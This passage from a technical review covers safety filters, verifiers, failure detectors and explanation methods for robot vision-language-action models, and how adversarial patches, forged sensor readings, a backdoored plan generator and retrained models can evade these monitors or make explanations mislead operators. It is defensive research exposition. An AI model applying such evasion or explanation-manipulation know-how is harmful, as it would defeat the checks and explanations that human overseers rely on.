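Sensing is the greatest weakness under attack. If an adversary makes the distance sensor report 6 metres instead of 1.8, as in the earlier example, the filter calculates a margin of 5.15 metres and lets the robot hit the carton. A filter that judges danger from the policy's own camera images is similarly vulnerable. Engineers can give the filter a second distance sensor and have it use the shorter of the two readings. An adversary would then have to fool both sensors to cause a collision, but could still stop the robot unnecessarily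 by fooling either one.

Some guards need no view of the surroundings. *Inspect Robots* mentions a common one that limits how far the robot can move in a single action, to prevent sudden movements that could damage it. A forged image can't switch this guard off, but the guard does little against harm done slowly. With a limit of 2 centimetres per action and ten actions a second, an arm can still move 20 centimetres in a second. Guards and braking rules also can't detect whether the arm has picked up the wrong object.

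### Programs that judge a VLA's actions

To catch errors of that sort, a checker needs some grasp of the task. Wan and colleagues group checkers by the source of their judgement:

| Source of judgement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | An operator who takes over before a mistake | Costly, and people can disagree |
| A written rule or proof | The braking rule | Wrong if the rule, the sensing or the model of motion is wrong |
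| A separate trained network | A model that scores proposed actions | Unreliable on situations unlike its training data |
| The policy's own signals | A detector that reads the policy's uncertainty | Misses failures that look normal to the policy |

They find that judgements that need fewer resources and are made more often usually reveal less about whether the robot is doing its task properly.

A checker's average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well it guards a robot. If a checker is right 99% of the time, its errors may not matter much when engineers use it to sort training recordings. But an adversary, or a policy trained to score well, can seek out the 1% of cases it gets wrong. Wan and colleagues conclude that a checker that decides whether a robot may act should have no weak region that a search can find. All the accuracy figures and improvements they collected came from tests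 without such a search.

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast checker called HDH. The VLA π0.5 proposes two short action sequences, and a small network predicts which is more likely to lead to success. The network learned from 100 runs per task, labelled only by whether each run succeeded. In four simulated tasks, HDH achieved 82.3% success, compared with 78.8% for the VLA alone and 77.5% for a random choice between the two sequences. With 600 runs per method, chance could explain gaps of this size. On three real tasks, HDH raised success by more, from 44.7% to 67.3%.

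HDH's clearest advantage is speed. It added about 0.04 seconds to a decision that already took 0.68 seconds. When the team used GPT-6 Astra as the checker instead, a typical decision took 7.4 seconds, during which the warehouse robot would travel 11 metres. Neither large model the team tried had a higher success rate than HDH.

HDH would be a weak defence against a forged image because it reads features from the VLA's own visual encoder. A patch that disrupts the encoder would affect both the proposals and the scores. HDH also always picks one of the two sequences, so if both are dangerous, the robot carries out a dangerous one. Hsieh and colleagues set out to measure success, speed and the value of remembering past actions, not resistance to attack.

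Other scorers depend on the camera too. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rephrase the instruction in several ways, generate actions for each version and pick the action that best matches the instruction and the current image. They report a gain of 45 percentage points on real tasks. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026), a vision-language model uses the first image to draw the path the gripper should follow, and the checker favors actions that stay close to that path. A sign that appears later cannot change the path, but a forged first image would mislead the checker for the whole task. Both papers report gains on ordinary tasks, not on tasks under attack.

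### Failure detectors

A failure detector monitors a task in progress and raises an alarm. SAFE, one of the detectors in Wan and colleagues' survey, computes a failure score from the VLA's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Another, Sentinel, checks for erratic changes in the planned actions and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is still progressing.

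SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction. In a simplified version, engineers record the highest failure score in each of 99 successful runs, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and use the 95th as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall at any place in the order, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

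This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee can also fail when the robot moves to a new task. An adversary could look for a failure that produces normal activations, and Wan and colleagues warn that a failure can look familiar to the policy and so get a good score. SAFE and Sentinel both rely on the robot's camera images, SAFE through the activations of a model that processes them.

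### Checking a whole plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) checks a robot's written plan instead of its individual movements. It comes from the team behind MuTRAP, the backdoor that made a robot bring a plastic knife down on a model hand. A language model judges the plan one step at a time, using a written description of the objects in the home, their properties and their locations. PROTEA first removes from this description any objects that the plan does not involve. If the model accepts a step, a second call to the language model updates the description before the next step. This helps when a robot pours detergent into a glass and only later empties the glass into a coffee maker, because the updated description can record that the glass contains detergent.

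Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on plans from a household simulator. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into ordinary plans. In the easy cases the harmful steps were grouped at the start or end, and in the hard cases at least five harmless steps separated them. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

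| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

For these judges, PROTEA caused more false alarms and caught almost no additional harmful plans. When the models judged one step at a time, they flagged harmless actions such as walking towards a bin. PROTEA helped three weaker judges, which had caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans with the simpler method. Newer models might do better with either method. False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in a real home, where harmful plans are much rarer than in the test.

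PROTEA does not read the camera image directly, which protects it from a patch designed to disrupt a VLA's encoder. But a real robot has to build the description of the home from its sensors. If a forged image makes the robot mistake bleach for water, the description will list water, and the judge may approve a plan to serve the bleach. PROTEA assumes that the judge is trustworthy and its description is correct. It includes some plans whose harmful steps are spread out to make them hard to spot, but it reports no attack tailored to the judge.

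### Checking the camera against the joints

A checker can look for forged images by comparing them with readings from another sensor. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses the sensors in the robot's joints, which give the arm's true position. A program can then calculate where the arm should appear in the image. The checker compares this with where the VLA's visual features show that the model detects a robot. Many patches that work across tasks cause a mismatch because they either hide the arm from the model or make it detect a second one.

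The checker divides the image into small regions and measures the mismatch as:

D = √( Σ wₖ × dₖ² )

Here wₖ is the share of robot-like features in region k, and dₖ is the distance from that region to the nearest place where the arm should be. If 90% of the features lie on the arm and 10% lie on a patch 50 pixels away, D is about 16 pixels. When D exceeds a threshold, the checker masks the regions that contribute most to the mismatch and lets the VLA continue.

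Wang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. When they added a picture of a second robot arm, five camera-only detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.78, while the joint-based checker scored 0.97 with OpenVLA and 0.95 with π0. Some of the camera-only detectors did about as well as the joint-based checker against printed patches. Checks that rely on one image can fail badly when that image changes. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a check on a VLA's stated plan scored 0.996 when an attack swapped object names in the plan, but at most 0.69 under a standard attack on the image.

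On a real arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack. It succeeded in 5 of 20 trials with a patch in view, and in 16 of 20 with the patch in view and the checker on. The checker detected the patch in all 20 trials, but by the formula for trials without a failure, it could still miss up to 14% of such attacks.

The team also tried adaptive attacks in simulation. In the stronger test, the adversary knew exactly how the checker worked and designed patches to keep D low. Patches that disrupted the robot were still detectable, and those that escaped detection had little more effect than random noise. This test provides much better evidence than one against an adversary unaware of the checker. However, both adaptive attacks were variants of one existing attack, tested on one VLA and one set of tasks, and a better search might find patches that disrupt the robot without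 being detected.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can change how the model perceives an object without affecting how it perceives the arm. An image edited to show an apple in place of a doll could pass the check if the arm still appeared in the position measured by the joint sensors. A second real robot at the same table might cause false alarms, since the attacks the checker detected included a picture of a robot.

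## How can a robot explain a decision to its operator?

After a safety filter stops the warehouse robot or a failure detector raises an alarm, the operator still has to find out what happened. They may want to know why the robot stopped, why it did not go round the carton, what would have made it drive on, and what it will do next. No single method explains all of this, and two methods can give different explanations for the same question.

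### What people ask robots

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions from 100 people for *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025). The participants watched short videos of household robots at work or read a robot's report of what it had done while its owner was out. About 10% of their questions asked why the robot had done something, and 28% of those named an alternative, such as choosing a different fruit. Another 6% concerned possible problems, mostly in "what if" form, and 4% concerned future actions. The largest category, 21%, asked for facts about what the robot had done, which a good log can supply.

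Participants rated questions about possible problems most important, at 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions scored 3.58, the second lowest of 12 categories, although most research on explainable robots focuses on them. Warehouse operators may have other priorities, since participants mostly saw robots succeed at housework and never had to decide whether to intervene.

| Operator's question | Method | What it computes |
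|---|---|---|
| Why did it stop? | Attribution | How much the output changes when an input changes |
| What would have made it drive on? | Counterfactual | The smallest change to the scene that changes the decision |
| When does it stop in general? | Substitute model | Simple rules that mostly reproduce the policy's decisions |
| What will it do next? | Graph of states | How often each action led from one kind of situation to another |
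| Why didn't it go round? | Contrastive planning | The cost of the best plan that does go round |
| What in the network led to the stop? | Internal features | Which internal signals alter the action when someone changes them |

A language model can turn any of these results into a sentence. But Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it may make up an answer if it has no access to logs or explanation methods.

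### Scoring the inputs

An attribution scores how much each input mattered to a decision. The gradient method measures how fast an output y changes when input xᵢ changes slightly:

score of input i = ∂y/∂xᵢ

*Immersive Explainability* (2025) applies this to a mobile robot's forward speed and depth readings. A positive score means that the robot slows down as the distance shrinks, as one would expect for an obstacle ahead, and a negative score means that it speeds up. The scores leave out turning because combining it with forward speed would have been too complex to show to users. If a robot swerved around a carton without slowing down, the scores might not show that the carton mattered.

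Gradients can also fail to explain a decision when a robot has stopped, which is when an operator is likely to ask for a reason. The gradually braking robot sets its speed to ReLU(reading − 0.3). With a carton 20 centimetres away, its speed is zero and stays zero if the reading changes by a centimetre. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the distance is the only reason the robot is standing still.

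Masking covers or blurs part of the input, runs the policy again and measures how much the output changes. It can detect larger effects than a gradient, but it takes more computation. Masking a 100-by-100-pixel image one 10-by-10 square at a time requires 100 runs of the network. A third method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this method typically produces sharper maps than gradients do and takes less computation than masking.

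### Finding what would change the decision

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the situation that would have changed the decision. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define it for a policy π that takes action a in state s:

find the s′ closest to s for which π(s′) = a′, where a′ is a different action

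In one example from the game Space Invaders, removing one enemy from the screen changes the agent's action from moving left and shooting to moving right.

A program can search for the closest s′ directly when there are only a few inputs. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same search on images often finds an adversarial perturbation. Its changes to the image are too small to notice, so they don't give the operator an understandable reason for the decision.

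Both teams therefore train a network to generate realistic images. Olson's team trains one network to compress the game image into a short code that excludes information about the agent's action, and a second to rebuild the image from that code and the agent's action probabilities. To produce a counterfactual, the program shifts the probabilities towards the other action and generates a new image.

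Samadi and colleagues also give the generator a saliency map and penalise changes outside the marked regions. In one example, a simulated car accelerates on a highway, and a user asks when it would slow down without changing lanes. The generated image shows the car surrounded by other vehicles. The saliency map makes the search easier, but if the map misses something that mattered to the decision, the penalty discourages the generator from changing that part of the image.

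Anyone with access to the policy can run it on the new image to check that the decision changes. Even if it does, the scene may be impossible, or a smaller change might have been enough.

### Simpler models of the policy

An engineer can also fit a simpler model that makes mostly the same decisions as the policy. A common choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. A method called VIPER records the policy's decisions in many states and fits a tree to them. It then runs the tree in simulation, looks up what the policy would have done in the states the tree reaches, adds these examples and fits a new tree. These runs are useful because the tree's small errors lead it into states that the policy's own runs may never include. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

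*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) also describes policies that are decision trees from the start. Such a tree explains the robot's decisions exactly, though it may control the robot less well than a network would. If the robot keeps its network, the tree only approximates how the network decides.

A graph of states is better suited to questions about what a robot will do next. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same team's earlier method, CAPS. CAPS records up to 500 steps of behaviour, groups similar states and labels the groups in English. Arrows show which actions lead from one group to another and how often. For the warehouse robot, an arrow might show that braking with an obstacle close ahead led to a standstill in 97% of cases.

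xSRL adds estimates of future reward and future safety violations to each group. The estimate for safety violations is:

Q_risk(s, a) = average of ( c₀ + γ × c₁ + γ² × c₂ + … )

Here cₖ is the safety cost k steps after the robot takes action a in state s, and γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later costs. A separate network learns this estimate from recorded behaviour, so the method doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

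Shefin and colleagues report errors below 33.5% in estimated risk across two test environments, which is a wide margin for a safety estimate. Averaging over a group can also hide a dangerous state. If 19 states in a group have a 2% risk of collision and one has a 90% risk, the graph shows 6.4% for the group.

### Comparing answers about one stop

The two-input network from the verification example is small enough to compare attribution, a counterfactual and a decision tree exactly. It stops the robot when m is above zero:

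m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4

Here x₁ is floor brightness and x₂ is obstacle nearness. The operator asks why the robot stopped at the reading (1, 0.5), where m is 0.6.

| Method | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution by gradient | The slope of m is 0 for brightness and 2 for nearness | Only nearness mattered |
| Attribution by masking | Setting brightness to zero lowers m by 0.5; setting nearness to zero lowers it by 1.0 | Nearness mattered most, and brightness half as much |
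| Counterfactual | The smallest change that flips the decision lowers nearness from 0.5 to 0.2 | The robot would have driven on if the obstacle had been further away |
| Decision tree | One question fits most of the network's decisions | The robot stops whenever nearness is above 0.2 |

The two attributions disagree because they measure different changes. When brightness changes slightly, its effects on the two ReLU terms cancel out. Setting brightness to zero switches off the second term, so the effects no longer cancel. If the masking program had dimmed the floor to 0.8 instead of zero, m would have stayed the same and brightness would have scored zero. An operator who sees only the scores cannot tell which replacement the program used.

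The counterfactual is correct, and its change of 0.3 matches the decision radius that branch and bound found. But it describes only the smallest change that would alter the decision. The nearness of 0.5 is a sufficient reason for this stop, because at that value the robot stops at any brightness from zero upwards. None of the calculations in the table proves this.

The tree agrees with the network on 98% of inputs if brightness and nearness are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. They disagree only when the floor is dark. At a brightness of 0.05 and a nearness of 0.3, m is −0.05, so the robot drives on where the tree predicts a stop. If the data used to fit the tree came only from well-lit aisles, the tree would match the network on all of that data and would not reveal this fault. Only the masking result suggests that brightness could matter.

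### Asking a planner about the alternative

A robot with an explicit planner can answer a "why not?" question by planning again. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that explains a plan by generating a contrasting one. If the operator asks why the warehouse robot did not go round the carton, the system can find the best plan that uses the next aisle and compare it with the original. Suppose the detour adds 60 metres, which takes 40 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, and the planner expects staff to clear the carton within 30 seconds. The system can then answer that waiting should be 10 seconds faster.

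This answer comes from the same planner and costs as the original decision, so it should describe the planner's choice accurately. It does not cover errors in perception. If the camera network mistook a shadow for a carton, the planner compared two ways of dealing with a carton that was not there. A VLA that maps images directly to movements has no such planner to query.

### Features inside a VLA

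To explain a VLA's decision, researchers can examine its activations. One method is to fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts something researchers can check, such as whether the gripper is holding an object. An accurate probe shows that the network contains this information, but not that the information affects the robot's movements. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe what the robot does.

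In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for units associated with words such as "slow" and "fast". Each unit they studied adds a fixed pattern to the network's calculation, and they labelled the unit by the words this pattern makes most likely. They then held groups of units with similar labels at a fixed value. In simulation, holding the "fast" groups fixed made OpenVLA's movements 28% larger on average than holding the "slow" groups fixed.

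In 10 runs per setting on a real arm running the VLA π0-FAST, the "low" group produced the lowest movements and the "slow" group the slowest. The "high" and "fast" groups had little effect, possibly because the robot already moved high and fast. For speed, the team compared only the movements the model proposed, while the arm carried out the unaltered ones. Random groups also had little effect, so the labels seem to carry some information. But the team warns that a "slow" group can mix slow, careful movement with being stuck, and an operator would need to tell these apart.

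*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses features in advance and checks them against known facts about the robot. Researchers are then less likely to invent a label to fit something they notice in a few recordings.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested whether VLAs act on objects or on remembered positions. They recorded a VLA's activations during one task, then inserted them while the VLA faced a different scene and instruction. In simulation, π0.5 reproduced the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two other VLAs, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a real arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres before inserting the activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and tried to grasp whatever was there, even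 when the spot was empty.

These results suggest that the inserted activations encode positions. They are weaker evidence about how a VLA normally works, because a policy that correctly located an object in each new image would also have to represent its position before moving. In the simulated tests, the team inserted the activations into late layers of the part that generates movements, where one would expect to find positions. Tests without inserted activations provide better evidence. When Grant and colleagues moved a basket five centimetres, a VLA put a can of soup on the floor instead of in the basket. An operator's screen might show "placing soup in basket" while the robot was moving to a fixed place.

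They also tested whether instructions caused the actions. On one set of simulated tasks, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99% of the time with an instruction and 96% without one. On another set, where the scene did not reveal the goal, its success rate fell from 99% to 12% without an instruction. "Because you asked me to" would therefore be a poor explanation for most of its successes on the first set, even though probes can easily read the instruction from the activations.

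Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from a small number of features to try to make them easier to interpret. The rebuilt activations can closely match the originals numerically but lose information the robot needs. When Grant's team averaged over the 50 positions from which π0.5 generates its action sequence, the rebuilt activations captured more than 95% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 90% to 3%.

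### An explainer for each module

Operators often don't know which part of a robot caused a problem, so they ask general questions such as "What happened?". HEXAR, the system that Love and colleagues built, gives each module its own explainer and uses a selector to choose between them. They tried it on a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, which carried out household errands using five modules:

- For the task planner, a language model reads the instruction, the plan and any errors.
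- For navigation, a language model reads the navigation logs.
- For speech, a fixed template reports that the robot ran out of time to finish speaking.
- For asking people for help, a causal model finds a change that would have led to success.
- For recommending pizzas, an attribution method called LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most.

The selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or a skill failed. If so, it uses the explainer for the module where the problem occurred. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the question.

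The team staged 20 situations with known causes, such as blocking the robot's path, leaving it plugged into its charger or having a person refuse to help. They ran each situation with three instructions and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 combinations. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the same information, and with a version of HEXAR that ran all five explainers and merged their answers. Three co-authors marked the answers without knowing which system had produced them. An answer counted as accurate if it gave the root cause and contained nothing false.

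| System | Gave the root cause | Included something false | Accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| Single language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

The merged version usually found the cause but often added an error from an irrelevant explainer. When the robot was plugged into its charger, for example, the merged answer correctly mentioned the charger but also cited a nonexistent fault in the plan as a cause. HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the other case, the plan had left out a trip to the living room, but the selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information.

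HEXAR's advantage could be smaller in other settings. Most of the staged situations had one clear problem, which suits a selector that starts by looking for failures. The single language model was competitive on most modules and did poorly mainly in situations that involved asking people for help, which made up 8 of the 20. All three systems used a language model with 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one might handle long logs better. HEXAR also depends on a modular design, because its selector has nothing to choose between if one VLA does everything from reading the camera to moving the motors.

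### Are the explanations true without an attack?

Love's team could check HEXAR's answers because they had caused the problems themselves, but nobody knows in advance what a neural network's saliency map should show. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used such maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. Only three of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers had further experimental support.

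They then tested three claims of their own by changing the agents' games. The first came from Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The maps strongly marked a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should have marked the tunnel wherever it was. When they moved or mirrored the bricks, the marking changed considerably, even when they moved the ball and paddle too.

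The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Altering the score affected the agent's performance, but the maps looked much the same whether the alteration did a lot of harm or only a little. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support the impression that enemies near the player got stronger marks than distant ones, and moving the enemies made almost no difference to the marks.

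Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them. Their tests covered one type of agent and two games, and examined what people infer from the maps more than the maps themselves. The first Breakout map, for example, may have been accurate for that one image, and the mistake may have been to assume that the agent would treat every tunnel the same way. Some saliency methods have a more basic problem in that they produced the same maps even after researchers had randomised the network's weights, according to a study cited by Olson and colleagues.

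Cheng and colleagues describe a common test of faithfulness. Researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important and check that performance drops, then remove only the other inputs and check that performance hardly changes. *See like a Robot* (2026) reports the first half of this test on a VLA that receives three-dimensional coordinates as well as colour images. A gradient map of the coordinates was concentrated on the target object. When the researchers masked the coordinates of the target and the robot, success on eight simulated tasks fell from 52.9% to 42.1%. These coordinates helped, but the VLA kept about four-fifths of its success without them, probably because it could still use the colour images. The test can't separate the effect of the target's coordinates from that of the robot's.

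A map that looks sensible does not guarantee a reliable robot either. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) compares maps from several robot policies on one task. The policy whose maps best matched human intuition was less robust to changed backgrounds than two policies whose maps sometimes marked details that people would consider trivial. The comparison of maps uses only three selected examples, so it is just a reason for caution when judging a policy by how its maps look.

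*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a closer match between maps and performance in Duckietown, a model town for small self-driving robots. Of three policies trained in simulation, the one whose maps changed least on real roads also drove furthest on them. With only three policies, this could be a coincidence, and the paper cautions that a plausible map does not guarantee successful control.

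## Do explanations hold when the inputs are manipulated?

A robot computes a saliency map from the same camera image and network that produce its action, and a VLA's written reasons also come from that image. Someone who alters the image may therefore alter the explanation, whether or not the robot's action changes. An operator who checks the explanation for signs of a problem may be relying on something the attacker has manipulated.

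### What an attack can do to an explanation

Some attacks change the explanation without changing the action. For example, a warehouse robot correctly stops for a carton, but the explanation map on the operator's screen highlights a ceiling lamp. The operator may decide that the stop was a mistake and send the robot on. If they report a fault instead, engineers may spend days looking for a camera problem that does not exist.

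Other attacks change the action but leave the explanation unchanged. The robot drives towards the carton while the map still highlights the painted lines, as it does in any clear aisle. An operator who takes the familiar map to mean that the robot is working normally would be better off without it.

An attack can also change both the robot's decision and the map that explains it, and keep the map from marking whatever the adversary altered. For example, a sticker on a shelf could make the robot swerve while the map marks a pallet across the aisle. If the operator moves the pallet and leaves the sticker up, the next robot will swerve too. A change in the explanation is not always a fault, because it would have been useful if the map had marked the sticker.

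The toy network used earlier, m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4, can produce each of these effects. Here x₁ is floor brightness, x₂ is obstacle nearness, and the robot stops when m is above zero. The explanation is the gradient of m.

| Effect of the attack | Reading | Decision | Scores (brightness, nearness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the explanation changes | (1, 0.5) to (0.72, 0.78) | Stop, still stop | (0, 2) to (1, 1) |
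| Only the decision changes | (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.19) | Stop to drive on | (0, 2), still (0, 2) |
| Both change, and the scores mislead | (0.05, 0.3) to (0.35, 0.3) | Drive on to stop | (1, 1) to (0, 2) |

In the last row, somebody shines a lamp on a dark floor. The extra light makes the robot stop, yet the new score for brightness is zero. An operator would look for an obstacle that had come closer, although only the light had changed. The gradient is accurate, since slightly more or less light would now make no difference, but it doesn't show what made the robot stop, which is what the operator wants to know.

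### Why the explanation can change before the decision does

At (1, 0.5), the gradient stays at (0, 2) for as long as brightness is greater than nearness. If an adversary lowers brightness and raises nearness by ε each, the two become equal when:

1 − ε = 0.5 + ε, so ε = 0.25

The proof that the robot will stop holds for changes to the inputs of up to 0.3, but between 0.25 and 0.3 the explanation can switch from "only nearness mattered" to "both mattered equally". The robot isn't close to driving on when this happens. At (0.72, 0.78), m is 1.1, compared with 0.6 at the original reading.

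The general cause is curvature, or how quickly the slope of the learned function changes. Let g be the gradient at some input and H the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. For a smooth network, a small perturbation δ has roughly these effects:

change in output ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

change in gradient ≈ Hδ

The decision changes only if the output crosses zero, but the explanation changes whenever H is large in the direction of δ, even if the output is far from zero. A 100-by-100 image can change in 10,000 independent directions, and to a first approximation only the one along g affects the output. In the thousands of other directions, the decision would stay the same but the explanation might change.

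A small ripple in the function is enough to make its explanations unstable. Suppose training had added 0.01 × sin(100·x₁) to the toy network's margin, m. The ripple never shifts m by more than 0.01, so it would hardly ever change a decision. But near (1, 0.5), the score for brightness would now swing between −1 and +1, and changing the brightness by about 0.03 could move the score from one extreme to the other.

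*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, credits Dombrowski and colleagues with a geometric account of why explanations can change abruptly. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is piecewise constant. Crossing a boundary between linear pieces barely affects the output but abruptly changes the explanation. For the gradient of one fixed network, the size of this change is bounded because the network has a limited number of pieces, so the taxonomy's claim that the change can be made arbitrarily large cannot be true in that case.

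Explanation methods that make larger changes to the input can be more stable. Masking, which sets an input to zero, gives brightness about half the score of nearness at both (1, 0.5) and (0.72, 0.78), because it measures each input's effect over a much larger change than the gradient does.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first studied attacks on explanations in networks that label photographs. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, credit Ghorbani and colleagues with introducing these attacks in 2019. Ghorbani's team showed that changes too small to notice could drastically distort the saliency map without changing the predicted label. Also in 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated explanations with a method that penalised any change in the prediction.

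An adversary can also choose the label and the explanation together. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports this for four major types of explanation method, tested on standard image sets and on tasks such as skin cancer diagnosis. It identifies one root cause as the frequent misalignment between the network and its explainer, which lets a single input produce both the label and the explanation the adversary wants.

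It also found that the attacks transferred poorly and suggested using this as a defence. One could, for instance, run a second explanation method and treat disagreement as a warning. The warning would be noisy, since two methods can disagree without an attack, as the gradient and masking do on the toy network.

The early attacks needed access to the network's weights or many attempts, but the attack by Pesce and colleagues needs only the network's predictions and explanations, and alters each image in a single step. They tested three attribution methods on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs. Their changes disturbed the explanations far more than random noise of comparable strength did, especially for the transformer, while the predicted probabilities stayed close to the originals. This suggests that showing a robot's saliency maps to anyone nearby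 is risky, because it gives an adversary some of the information this attack requires.

### Attacks on agents that act

In *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations*, Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020) extended this work to agents that make a series of decisions. They trained agents with the reinforcement learning algorithms A3C and DQN on the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They explained the agents' decisions using the gradient of the chosen action's score and the Jacobian, which here measures how each pixel affects the agent's estimate of its future score.

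Huai and colleagues' adversary could alter only one part of the screen, always with the same faint pattern. It aimed to change the agent's action while keeping the map from marking the altered part. In one Pong image, a pattern in a 20-by-20-pixel corner changed the action from down to up, and the Jacobian map did not mark the corner. This is the same kind of misdirection as the sticker and the pallet. However, it is a single image, and Huai and colleagues do not report how often the map missed the altered region.

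The attack's effect on the agents' scores depended on which images were altered. Altering 10% of the images in a game, at moments when the agent's options were about equally good, left the score close to normal. Altering the 10% where the choice mattered most lowered it much further. Someone who monitored only the score would probably miss an attack limited to unimportant moments, but that attack also does little harm. The warehouse robot's adversary needs just one wrong decision in front of the carton, and an average score would reveal it too late.

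Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested something closer to a robot. They attacked four simulated agents that use a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change. For a simulated arm reaching for a target, they masked patches of one image to find out which parts affected the agent's action. They then repeated this under five types of attack that made faint changes to the image, and averaged the results:

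| Agent | Share of the map on the target, no attack | Share under attack |
|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Dreamer | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Dreamer-Pro | 3.7% | 2.8% |

Under attack, the share of each map on the target fell by about a quarter to two fifths for every agent. But even without an attack, more than 96% of each map lay off the target. The target fills only a small part of the image, and some of the off-target share was presumably on the arm, which also matters to the action. The centre of the marked area moved away from the target for two agents and towards it for the other two. *ARB4WM* treats these maps only as supporting evidence, because they come from one frame of one task.

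In its other experiments, attacks during the first half of a task generally did more damage than attacks during the second half, because the agents' memory carried the errors forward. This points to a problem that image classifiers do not have, since a saliency map of the current image cannot mark a cause in an earlier one. If somebody fed the warehouse robot a forged image ten seconds ago, the operator may now see a genuine image and a map that marks only parts of it.

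### Altered networks and substitute explainers

An adversary who can change the network's weights can alter its explanations without touching the image. Huai and colleagues also retrained finished DQN agents so that they played as well as before but had different gradient maps. This imitates an adversary who publishes an altered model for others to download. On Pong, only about 10% of the 706 highest-scoring pixels, out of 7,056, were still in the top 706 after retraining, which is the overlap expected by chance.

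The low overlap shows that the map changed, but the new map could still be accurate if retraining led the agent to use different pixels. Removing the marked pixels and measuring the effect on the agent's play would have helped show whether it is. Huai and colleagues also do not report how much the map changes after the same retraining without the attack.

Grad-CAM is a popular method that produces a coarse heat map from a late layer of a network. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes networks trained to stay accurate while their Grad-CAM maps mark meaningless regions, such as the borders of the image. These maps are about as spread out as normal ones, so their overall shape does not reveal the attack.

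The proposed defence is to explain the difference between the scores for competing answers instead of a single score. The toy network's margin m is such a difference, and it shows why this could help. If an adversary added 5 × brightness to the scores for both stopping and driving on, every decision and the explanation of m would stay the same, but an explanation of the stopping score alone would show brightness as the most important input.

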